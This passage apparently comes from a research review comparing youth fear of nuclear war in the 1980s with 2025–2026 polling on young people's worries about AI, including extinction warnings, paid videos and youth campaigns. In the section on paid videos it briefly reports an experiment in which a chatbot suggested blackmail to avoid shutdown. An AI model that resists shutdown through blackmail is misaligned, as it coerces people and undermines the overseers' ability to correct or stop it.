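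Slightly more students thought they could do something than did it. At Wesleyan, 33 percent thought they could personally do something about nuclear war, as did 29 percent of the 327 young Finns Wahlstrom surveyed in 1984. Fifty-two percent of the Finns believed that war is intrinsic to human nature, and those who did were more likely to feel unable to do anything about it. This belief is close to fatalism, but it concerns war in general, and someone who holds it could still think nuclear war avoidable.

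The West German study can't supply a better figure, because activists had handed out many of its forms.

### Why so few acted

Campaigners preferred to explain inaction by numbing, the idea that shutting fear down uses up the energy people would need to act. An experiment by McClenney and colleagues gives this some support, because participants who showed less denial were more likely to act for arms control. But people who score high on a denial questionnaire may simply find the subject uninteresting. Fiske warned that researchers who think about nuclear war all day easily assume that everyone else feels the same urgency and must be suppressing it.

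She gave more weight to *salience*, meaning how often an issue comes to mind. Activists thought about nuclear war more often than other people did, though still only for several minutes a day. When an issue becomes salient, people's existing reactions get stronger. This fits the response to *The Day After*, when viewers rang antinuclear groups, mostly for information. The effect faded within weeks and no new movement followed, so reminding people of the danger was not enough to make them act on it.

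Activists also believed, unlike the average person, that they could make a difference. This went with a belief that they controlled their own lives in general. Their friends and families usually supported their activism.

Fiske then asked whether the average person was wrong. She argued that someone deciding whether to write to a senator has to weigh the trouble of writing against the size of the danger multiplied by how much one letter would reduce it. Some analysts thought that even public opinion as a whole rarely changed foreign policy. If they were right, and one letter would not reduce the danger at all, then doing nothing is reasonable, however horrible nuclear war would be.

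Politics also has a division of labour, in which most citizens do little beyond voting on any subject and leave the rest to people with more time or conviction. Fiske noted that the few activists kept the issue in front of everyone else. Pollsters could then record that three-quarters of the country wanted a freeze, and people who told them so contributed a little even if they did nothing more.

Surveys can't separate people with a low sense of efficacy from people who have good reason not to act, because both groups say that nothing they do will matter. The difference is whether they are right, and Fiske thought nobody knew. If numbing explained people's inaction, offering them a practical step should have made little difference until somebody had dealt with their fear. But the freeze campaign attracted millions of new activists in 1982 by offering a proposal they could sign and vote for,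 which suggests that many of those who had stayed at home were waiting for something worth doing.

### Fear with nothing to do

That figure for the freeze comes from "Scared stiff," a January 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by JoAnn Valenti and Peter Sandman, a Rutgers University journalism professor who was active in the movement. They believed in numbing and thought inaction in the face of nuclear war was irrational, the opposite of Fiske's conclusion, but they also thought that frightening people further would make it worse.

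The research on frightening messages did not obviously support Sandman and Valenti. In a well-known 1953 experiment, ninth-graders who heard a frightening lecture on tooth decay and oral cancer changed their habits less than those who heard a milder one, and textbooks long taught that too much fear backfires. Two later reviews concluded instead that the more frightening the message, the more people changed. Sandman and Valenti replied that nearly all these studies dealt with subjects such as seat belts and tetanus shots, which the audience had not cared much about beforehand. Researchers had good ethical reasons not to terrify people who were already terrified. The few studies that came close to testing anxious audiences found that milder messages worked as well on them, and sometimes better.

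From this they made what they called a wager that speeches like Caldicott's would energize committed activists and alert people who had never thought about the matter, but would further numb those who were already numb. They compared the last group to someone in a burning house, who has no use for vivid pictures of house fires.

They argued that people needed anger at those responsible, love for the people they wanted to protect, hope that something would work, and something to do. The action should be easy and public, and it should feel effective. They admitted that hope could run out. By 1985 many people who had joined for the freeze no longer believed in it, and some had gone back to doing nothing.

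The part about hope is well supported. Sandman and Valenti cite a review that found strong evidence that people are more inclined to act on solutions they think effective, however frightened they are. There is much weaker support for the claim that fear *paralyses* people who see no solution, and the same review found only inconsistent support for the related idea that people can bear more fear when they have a remedy. Fiske's calculation predicts that extra fear makes no difference to whether people who see no solution act, and the research on seat belts suggests it might even help.

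An experiment could settle this by frightening some people, giving others a reason to think they could make a difference, and giving a third group both. McClenney's study, judging by its summary, gave participants one kind of message or the other, never both. It found that fear made men less likely to act, as the paralysis account predicts, but made women more likely to. People were somewhat more inclined to act after *The Day After*. Schofield and Pavelchak also measured a fall in people's belief that they could make a difference, but Fiske, drawing on many studies of the film, concluded that it had essentially no effect on that belief. Sandman and Valenti's advice to give frightened people something useful to do is sensible even if their account of paralysis is wrong, because hope seems to encourage action by itself.

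### Which came first

Worry alone was a poor predictor of who would act. Millions of adults said they feared nuclear war, but hardly any of them did anything about it. Worry combined with a belief that one could make a difference was a better predictor. In a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw, activists worried more than the general public and thought nuclear war more likely, but they were also more convinced that citizens could prevent it and felt a moral duty to try. Frightened pupils in Toronto felt less powerless than other pupils, and Soviet teenagers were both more worried and more hopeful than American teenagers.

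The one real exception is *Activism Against Nuclear Weapons Build‐up* (Waldron, Baron and colleagues, 1988), which followed students over time around the 1984 presidential primaries. Nervousness about the arms race and a feeling of moral obligation both made students more likely to work for candidates who opposed the build-up of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had found quite different causes for other kinds of antinuclear activism. Worried students may need the least confidence to act in an election, because the campaign is already under way, somebody hands out the tasks, and the voting date is fixed.

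Most of the other studies compared activists with everyone else at one moment, so they can't show whether confidence made people join or joining made them confident. Someone who goes to meetings hears about warheads every week, which raises worry, and sees other people turning up, which raises hope. Sandman and Valenti thought action usually came first, and gave an example from people who collected signatures, who found that passers-by were more likely to read the leaflet after signing the petition than before. A survey taken a week later would have found that signers knew and cared more about nuclear weapons than people who had walked past, and a researcher could easily have concluded that this was why they had signed.

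## Young people and warnings that AI could end humanity, 2025 to 2026

Teenagers in the 1980s learned about nuclear war mainly from television. People who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone have tried to reach the public through YouTube and TikTok, and until September 2026 they usually had to pay for a large audience.

### Paid videos and a resignation post

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how some campaigners then turned to the general public by sponsoring people who already made popular videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science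 show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 such projects. In Berkeley, California, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their output dealt with AI's effects on society, a topic that covered job losses as well as catastrophe.

A more frightening title could attract many more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and it then drew 10 million views. Some creators who were paid to post about the risk didn't share the fear. Hank Green, who did the paid post for SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking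 it "silly to think AI would kill us". None of the published view counts gives viewers' ages, so they don't show how many were teenagers.

The warnings reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In a post on X, Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that week. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly agreed with Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent.

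By the end of the month, CBS News had covered the subject on national television in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), and CNN had reported on frightened parents in *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026). The CNN report begins with Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, who read the warnings on her phone a block from the school where she had just left her four-year-old. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on jobs and had followed the subject far more closely than most parents, so her reaction doesn't show how many others were as shaken.

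As in the 1980s, critics accused adults of manufacturing the fear. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, blamed AI companies. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes him as saying they "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless".

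Experts' estimates of the risk differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some experts count only the death of everyone as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Hinton himself said that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", but people rarely include that caution when they quote the number.

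### Unease about AI in general

Most surveys of young people's feelings about AI don't mention extinction. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, with the investment firm GSV Ventures, surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that in a year the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent, the share who felt hopeful fell from 27 to 18 percent, and the share who felt angry rose from 22 to 31 percent. Their use of AI barely changed, with just over half using it at least weekly. They attributed their misgivings to AI's effect on their thinking and careers, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

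The Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | Ages 18–29, more concerned (%) | Ages 18–29, more excited (%) | Ages 65 and over, more concerned (%) |
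|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 25 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 19 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 19 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 14 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 11 | 59 |

Older people's concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed level since. Young adults' concern jumped too, but has risen another 16 points since 2024. Pew collected the 2026 answers in June, so Coxon's post cannot explain them. The paid videos might explain a little of the latest rise, but the 2023 jump came before the campaigners began sponsoring them.

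Young adults are also more pessimistic about AI than older adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 48 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, compared with 37 percent of those 50 and over. Fewer young adults, 37 percent, expected it to be bad for them personally. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

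Much of this unease is mild. In the spring, the polling company YouGov (2026) let 1,099 American adults tick every feeling they had about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and only 23 percent "scared". *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll of 18 to 21 September, soon after Coxon's resignation, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In October, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

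### Jobs

Young people mention jobs more often than any other worry when they explain their views of AI. McClain and Park report that 73 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 61 percent in 2024. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026), a poll from March, found young adults the most pessimistic of any generation about jobs. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski thought poor prospects for entry-level workers might be driving the anger in the Walton survey, because the oldest respondents were the angriest.

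These answers measure how likely people think an outcome is, and people who expect job losses in general often feel fairly safe themselves. In August 2025, 62 percent of adults told YouGov (2025) that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but 22 percent of those in work worried about their current job, and 35 percent of those who had not retired worried about their future career. Young people are also more hopeful than older people on some economic questions. In May 2026, 45 percent of adults under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring economic gains for all, compared with less than a third of those over 45 (YouGov, 2026).

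### Extinction

Far fewer surveys have asked about the end of humanity, and the figures depend heavily on the question.

| When and whom | What the pollsters asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023; 20,810 adults | How concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April 2023; 1,000 adult citizens | The same, alongside eight other causes | 46%; fifth of nine |
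| August 2025; 1,128 adult citizens | Choose up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16%; fifth of eleven |
| May–June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Same voters | Name your two top issues | 6% named AI |
| September 2026; adults | How concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first two rows come from a deliberate comparison. In early April 2023, soon after technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in some AI research, YouGov found that 46 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. People objected to the poll on social media and in the press. Just before asking the question, YouGov had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened respondents into saying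 they were concerned.

YouGov therefore ran a second poll a few days later. It put the question about the pause after the one about extinction, asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI with eight other threats, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. The result was again 46 percent, so the order of the questions hardly mattered. But both polls named AI, so they can't show how many people would have thought of it by themselves.

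In the second poll, more people expressed concern when the question named a specific danger. Before hearing any particular cause, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same interview, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries about one way for humanity to end is worrying about the end of humanity. YouGov attributed the gap to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a specific story more convincing than a general one that includes it. It is also a reminder effect like the one in the Californian list of worries.

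The 2025 question required people to choose among possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid and AI. AI had also ranked fifth in 2023, but its share in 2025 was about a third as large. Part of the difference is that the 2025 poll asked about likelihood rather than concern. Depending on the question, a newspaper could truthfully report that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI or that five in six did not count it among the three likeliest causes.

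The 73 percent comes from a Quinnipiac poll taken in the month of Coxon's resignation. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads it as showing that most Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival, but the question measured worry, not perceived likelihood. Fear may well have grown since 2023, but the 73 percent is hard to compare with that year's 46 percent. "Potentially threaten" is a good deal weaker than "cause the end of", and Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone while YouGov's respondents answer online. Nobody has repeated the 2023 question since Coxon's post, so the size of any increase is unknown.

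A variant from March 2026 shows how loosely people answer these questions. YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so this figure should be higher than the figures for either from three years earlier, even if some opinions had changed since.

Roser mainly compared general attitudes in five surveys, where the form of the question also mattered. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, and in each survey only 9 percent gave a positive view of AI. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent chose good and 55 percent harm. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that finding is secure, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

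### Expecting the end and ranking it low

The 27 percent comes from a poll by the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In that poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two issues, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and did list AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected AI to end humanity, compared with about one in eighteen of the other voters. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority.

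Voters may care about extinction from AI and still not mention it when they can name only two issues, because a danger without a date seems less pressing than this month's rent. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical while voters see no effect on their own lives, and that opinion could shift fast once they do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it fear catastrophe. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked threats to human existence lowest among its possible concerns about AI, the Inquirer reports.

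### Young adults' answers

The 2023 poll is the best source on how concern varies by age. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. But the young were also more worried about climate change, asteroids and alien invasion, and 62 percent of them worried about the end of humanity in general, compared with 29 percent of the oldest group. Only nuclear weapons and world war worried people of all ages equally. The age gap over AI may therefore have little to do with AI.

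Among people who often used AI tools, 63 percent were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In the Walton survey three years later, daily users were the most hopeful and excited. The two surveys differ in their questions, years and age groups, so the results need not conflict. A person can also enjoy using an AI program while fearing what later ones might do.

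All these age comparisons come from people who had signed up to answer surveys for YouGov. The company weights its samples to resemble the population, but they aren't probability samples. Roser left such polls out because their results can be badly wrong, citing an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to a probability sample. Some respondents evidently click at random or as a joke. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 6 percent of those aged 18 to 29 included a zombie apocalypse among the most likely causes of human extinction, and none of those over 65 did. In the same poll, 21 percent of the younger group included AI, but only 293 of them answered, so that figure could easily be off by several points in either direction.

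### Minors

No survey of a probability sample appears to have asked anyone under 18 about extinction by AI. Two surveys with good samples of minors asked other questions about AI. The Walton survey included teenagers from the age of 14 and asked how AI made them feel. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 about how they use and see AI. Its results can be generalised to all American teenagers of that age who live with their parents, because the survey firm Ipsos found the participants through parents on its randomly recruited panel. When the teenagers could explain their views in their own words, job losses were among the worries they mentioned.

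The closest survey question to one about extinction comes from a 2024 poll reported by TIME, in which 47 percent of American teenagers said they were concerned that advanced AI might escape human control. More were concerned about misinformation (59 percent) and about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings (58 percent). Nearly two-thirds said they considered AI when planning their careers. A machine could escape control without killing anybody, so many of the 47 percent may have had something much less than extinction in mind. The teenagers were also asked about this concern directly rather than raising it themselves, and the poll came two years before Coxon's post. It is unknown how many children now think AI might kill them, or how often they think about it.

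### Scales, experiments and therapists

Psychologists have developed questionnaires to measure "AI anxiety", but the term covers much more than fear of extinction. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, used 21 items in four groups. The largest group concerns having to learn about AI, and the others concern losing one's job to it, AI being misused or slipping out of control, and unease about humanlike robots. A student who dreads a compulsory programming course can get a high score without ever having heard that AI might kill people. Li and Huang (2020), in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, did include existential risk as one of eight separate dimensions. A study that reports only a total score for "AI anxiety" cannot be evidence about fear of extinction.

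*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. They did not make people less concerned about present harms, although some critics of the warnings had feared they would. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

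These experiments are better evidence than anything from the 1980s that reading a warning raises worry, because participants were randomly assigned headlines. But they were adults who answered just after reading a few headlines. The experiments didn't measure distress or test whether the concern lasted a week, and reading a headline in a survey is mild compared with a teenager watching a month of videos from people they admire.

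Therapists have begun to describe clients who are distressed about AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley and says she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Thompson adds that clients outside the technology industry share the fear. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses "techistential dread" to mean the giddiness of not knowing whether a new advance will help or harm, which includes much more than fear of extinction. Coleman predicts that the number of such clients will rise exponentially but does not say how many there are now.

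Accounts like these show that some people are badly frightened, but not how many, since a therapist in Silicon Valley sees an unusual set of clients. It is also unclear whether the warnings caused the distress, because anxious people often attach their anxiety to whatever is in the news. These therapists were talking mostly about adults. A psychologist who advised parents in ParentMap admitted to being slightly terrified by the experts' warnings, but told parents to set aside the doomsday warnings for now and find out what their children were doing with chatbots in their bedrooms.

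### Young campaigners

The best-known youth group is Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in California in 2020, at the age of 15, as Encode Justice. Its first campaign opposed a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised risk assessments of defendants. It later also campaigned on jobs, autonomous weapons and loss of human control. In May 2024 it published *AI 2030*, a list of demands for world leaders to meet by 2030. It also co-sponsored a Californian bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A milder bill it co-sponsored, requiring those developers to publish their safety plans, became law a year later.

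Encode has had around a thousand members in some thirty countries, far fewer than the millions who joined the nuclear freeze. Most of what it has achieved came from a small staff working with legislators. Young people have other ways to take part. The Center for Youth and AI, a youth organisation, produced the 2024 teenage poll, and groups such as PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, accept members of any age. There is no reliable figure for how many teenagers belong to any of these groups.

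These groups have mixed aims, so their young members are not necessarily acting on a fear of extinction. Someone who joined Encode in 2020 was probably angry about unfair bail decisions. Nobody seems to have surveyed members about why they joined, or whether they became more worried about the end of humanity afterward.

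## Which findings plausibly carry over to AI

Until a survey asks a probability sample of minors whether they fear that AI will end humanity, we have to guess how teenagers feel about that risk from polls of adults and research on other threats. How much the nuclear studies can help depends on how similar nuclear war and AI seem to young people.

### How the two threats compare

Two governments controlled most of the nuclear weapons that teenagers feared in the 1980s, and American high school seniors' worry rose and fell with how hostile those governments looked. The most advanced AI is built by private companies, which Axios described in June 2025 as under pressure from shareholders, bosses and even the government to be first to superhuman intelligence. They told a few officials, but not Congress, what their models could do. Teenagers can't judge that race by how well two leaders get along.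 Young people are also suspicious of the leading figures in AI, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

Experts in the 1980s argued about how likely nuclear war was and how many people would survive it, but nobody doubted that the weapons could destroy cities. AI experts disagree about whether there is any danger of extinction. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. A teenager who isn't worried about AI can therefore find experts who aren't worried either, which makes it even harder than in the 1980s to treat calm as psychic numbing.

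Young people use AI themselves, unlike nuclear weapons. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) describes one such use, and someone who confides in a chatbot has something to lose if AI development stops. But AI also threatens young people in ordinary ways. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in which 3 percent had lost a job to AI and 24 percent knew someone affected. A young person who is "worried about AI" may be thinking of threats like these, whereas worry about the bomb nearly always meant worry about war.

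Photographs of Hiroshima and films of test explosions showed people what a nuclear attack looked like. The familiar images of a murderous AI come from fiction. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) opens with one of them, HAL, the computer with its own agenda in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lack of a real image makes the danger from AI easier to dismiss as a film plot, but it doesn't rule out fear, since most adults in Fiske's review pictured even nuclear war rather abstractly.

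Most of those who warned parents about nuclear war were doctors and campaigners outside the weapons programme, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said in a post that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. He knows the subject, but some people took his post for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

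Schools had time to write to parents before *The Day After* aired in 1983, but warnings about AI reach young people through YouTube and TikTok, where each viewer sees different ones and parents may not know what their child has seen. In 1982, ordinary people who were frightened of nuclear war could sign petitions and vote for one simple proposal, the freeze, whereas AI campaigners ask for several things, from published safety plans to an international halt. People can also refuse to use AI, and in a King's College London survey (2026), 48 percent of the British public said they would rather avoid it. Refusing may feel like taking action, but it does little to prevent extinction.

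### Climate change as a second test

Research on young people's fear of climate change can be used to check the nuclear findings, because it covers the generation now hearing about AI. Climate change is like AI in that it has no single date, is not controlled by a single government, and comes from things young people use every day. But it already causes floods and heatwaves that they can see, unlike human extinction from AI.

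The best-known survey of climate anxiety among young people, by Caroline Hickman and colleagues in 2021, covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Finland and the United States. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried, and more than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily life, according to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*. *How children make sense of climate change* cites the survey's finding that 56 percent believed "humanity is doomed".

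Like the task force's questionnaire, the survey made its purpose obvious, because it was about climate change and governments' responses to it. It also measured harm to daily life with a single question, and researchers using detailed scales have found much less impairment. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (Rodney-Wolf, Eisenschmidt and Schmitz, 2026) reviewed 51 studies. In one, 250 Italian high school students averaged 6.7 on an impairment scale from 5 to 25. In another, nearly 4,000 German pupils answered questions based on Hickman's and averaged 1.5 out of 4 for distress. These results don't refute the 45 percent, because Italy and Germany weren't among Hickman's ten countries and the Germans were younger. But they suggest that many who said yes meant something mild.

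"Doomed" is the survey answer closest to a fear of extinction, but its meaning is the least clear. In a survey in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 87 percent of teenagers agreed that humanity was doomed, though few of them can have expected everyone to die.

Hickman's defenders can fairly reply that the team measured feelings, not illness. Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, note that many scholars consider climate distress a healthy response to a real danger. But then the 45 percent figure can't show that climate change is making nearly half of young people unwell.

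### Counting the worried

The best-supported finding from the nuclear studies, seen most clearly in California, is that the share of young people found to be afraid depends on the question asked. This should carry over to AI if teenagers still answer questionnaires as they did in 1983, and the climate studies suggest that they do. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues found estimates ranging from 18 to 90 percent. In Australia, 89 percent of respondents aged 15 to 19 said they were at least somewhat concerned, while only 24 percent of those aged 18 to 24 reached the threshold of "sometimes" on a climate anxiety scale.

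One British study found a contrast fairly close to the Californian one. Sixty-eight percent of students aged 16 to 18 said they were at least quite anxious and worried about climate change. When the same students answered an open question about their feelings towards the future, 30 percent said they were hopeful and 15 percent said they were scared.

Adults' answers about AI vary just as much with the wording of the question. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. A few months earlier, 27 percent of voters had called extinction likely. Teenagers' answers about AI will probably depend on wording too, so the first headline about how many of them fear extinction by AI will mean little without the question they were asked.

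Worry about nuclear war also rose and fell with events and news. The Michigan surveys are strong evidence for the rise and fall, but they don't separate the effect of events from that of news coverage. Young adults' concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT came out. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Worry about climate change has probably grown too. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* contrasts Hickman's survey, in which 84 percent were at least moderately worried, with a 2009 Swedish survey in which 70 percent of children worried little or not at all. The Swedish children were younger, so age may explain part of the gap.

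Young people's worry about AI is likely to rise when something alarming happens. It is uncertain whether that worry will then fall as far as nuclear worry did. Boyer thought that moving nuclear tests underground helped the public forget the bomb in the 1960s. Chatbots will remain visible, but people may stop fearing something they use every day.

The evidence that girls report more fear than boys is weaker. Finnish girls feared nuclear war more often than Finnish boys, but researchers found no difference in Chicago or among the most frightened pupils in Toronto. The climate studies give better support, with girls reporting more worry or anxiety in countries as different as Norway, Kenya, China and Brazil. Girls may feel more fear or boys may admit less of it, and either explanation would probably apply to AI as well. Clearer Thinking found that being a woman predicted slightly more concern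 about AI, but its whole statistical model accounted for just 8 percent of the differences in concern between people. Girls are likely to report more fear of AI than boys, but the gap may be small.

### Illness and action

Many studies found that most young people who worried about nuclear war were not ill. The Finnish follow-up linked weekly fear to later mental disorder, but it is the only study supporting that link.

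The finding should carry over easily to AI if weekly fear of nuclear war was only a sign of existing vulnerability, because an anxious teenager will fear whatever catastrophe is in the news. If the fear itself did the damage, AI would have to be about as frightening as nuclear war for the finding to carry over, and nobody has shown that it is.

Climate research can't settle the question either, since 41 of the 51 studies surveyed people only once. In the largest, which covered 128,484 Norwegian pupils, those who worried more about the climate had more symptoms of depression but were also more likely to take part in organised leisure activities, which doesn't suggest that most of them were too frightened to function.

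Anxiety is common among today's teenagers whatever they think of AI. One in six reports symptoms, according to ABC News' *1 in 6 teens report anxiety symptoms and many go without help* (2026). Therapists will therefore meet anxious teenagers who talk about AI even if AI has made none of them anxious. But they may meet fewer of these teenagers than news coverage would lead them to expect. In *'There's no helpline'*, a study of support for climate distress in Britain, a counsellor said climate distress wasn't coming up in sessions with young people, although professionals were discussing it. The teenagers who often fear AI will probably be a vulnerable minority, but it is uncertain whether warnings about AI will make anyone ill.

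Nuclear researchers also found, mostly in cross-sectional studies, that worry seldom led to action unless people believed that action could help. Climate research weakens this finding. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that in Britain, concern about climate change alone made people of every age more likely to change their own habits and join in activism. But people who worry about the climate can take the train or eat less meat, while hardly any private habit affects whether AI kills everyone, so AI is more like nuclear weapons than climate change in this respect.

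Thompson and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on what happens to people who act. In 2024 they surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35, of whom 151 were environmental activists or volunteers, and questioned them again after six and twelve months. At six months, after adjusting for each person's starting point, the activists and volunteers had better wellbeing and more hope than the others, but also more distress about climate change. At twelve months their wellbeing was still better, and climate change was interfering less with their daily lives. The young people who weren't involved often talked about powerlessness. One said, "I feel like I can't do anything to help."

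These results fit the West German study, in which teenagers who expected war but did nothing fared worse than activists. They share its main weakness, because the participants chose whether to become activists. The average age was 27, and only 127 of the 241 answered the last survey. The team weighted the answers to allow for the characteristics of those who dropped out, but weighting can't fully correct for people who dropped out because activism had worn them out.

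Most young people who worry about AI will probably do nothing about it, just as most who worried about nuclear war did nothing. It is uncertain whether they would act if they believed more strongly that they could make a difference.

### Parents and politics

Children in the 1980s learned about nuclear war mainly from television and rarely discussed it with their parents. Today's teenagers will almost certainly hear about the risk of extinction from AI on a screen, but it is harder to predict whether they will discuss it with their parents. Adults in 1983 had lived with the bomb for decades and were used to not mentioning it. Many parents now are seeing the extinction warnings for the first time, on their own phones, like the mother in Shammas's report. Some will want to talk about them, and others will keep quiet because they are frightened themselves.

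Teenagers can now also ask a chatbot whether AI will kill everyone, and those who already confide in one may well do so. The nuclear studies have nothing comparable. It is also unclear whether talking to adults helps. Australian teenagers who talked more with older people about climate change were more worried and felt more betrayed, much as pupils who discussed nuclear war at home worried about it more. We don't know in either case whether the talking or the worry came first.

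It is well documented that adults' politics shaped which nuclear fears researchers studied and how people reported the results. The same dispute recurred over climate change. In The Appendix, Rebecca Onion writes that Bjorn Lomborg, who thinks the media exaggerate global warming, told of a Danish teenager who feared the planet would "explode". Lomborg added that "this scare was intended", much as Adelson and Finn had accused psychiatrists of terrorizing children.

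For this to happen with AI, views of the danger have to divide along political lines. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment made no significant difference to people's overall concern about AI, but YouGov's figures show a growing divide. In 2023, 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, about the same share as liberals. The conservative share has barely changed since, while the liberal share has risen to 61 percent. Adults will probably fight again over what children's fear means. The sides may be different this time, because companies that sell AI also warn about it, so critics can accuse the same company of both endangering children and frightening them.

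| Finding | Nuclear evidence | What must be alike | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share afraid depends on the question | Strong | How teenagers answer questionnaires | Likely |
| Worry rises and falls with events and news | Strong on the trend, weak on its cause | Events that young people notice | Likely to rise; uncertain whether it will fall as far |
| Girls report more fear than boys | Mixed | Boys' and girls' readiness to feel or admit fear | Likely, but perhaps a small gap |
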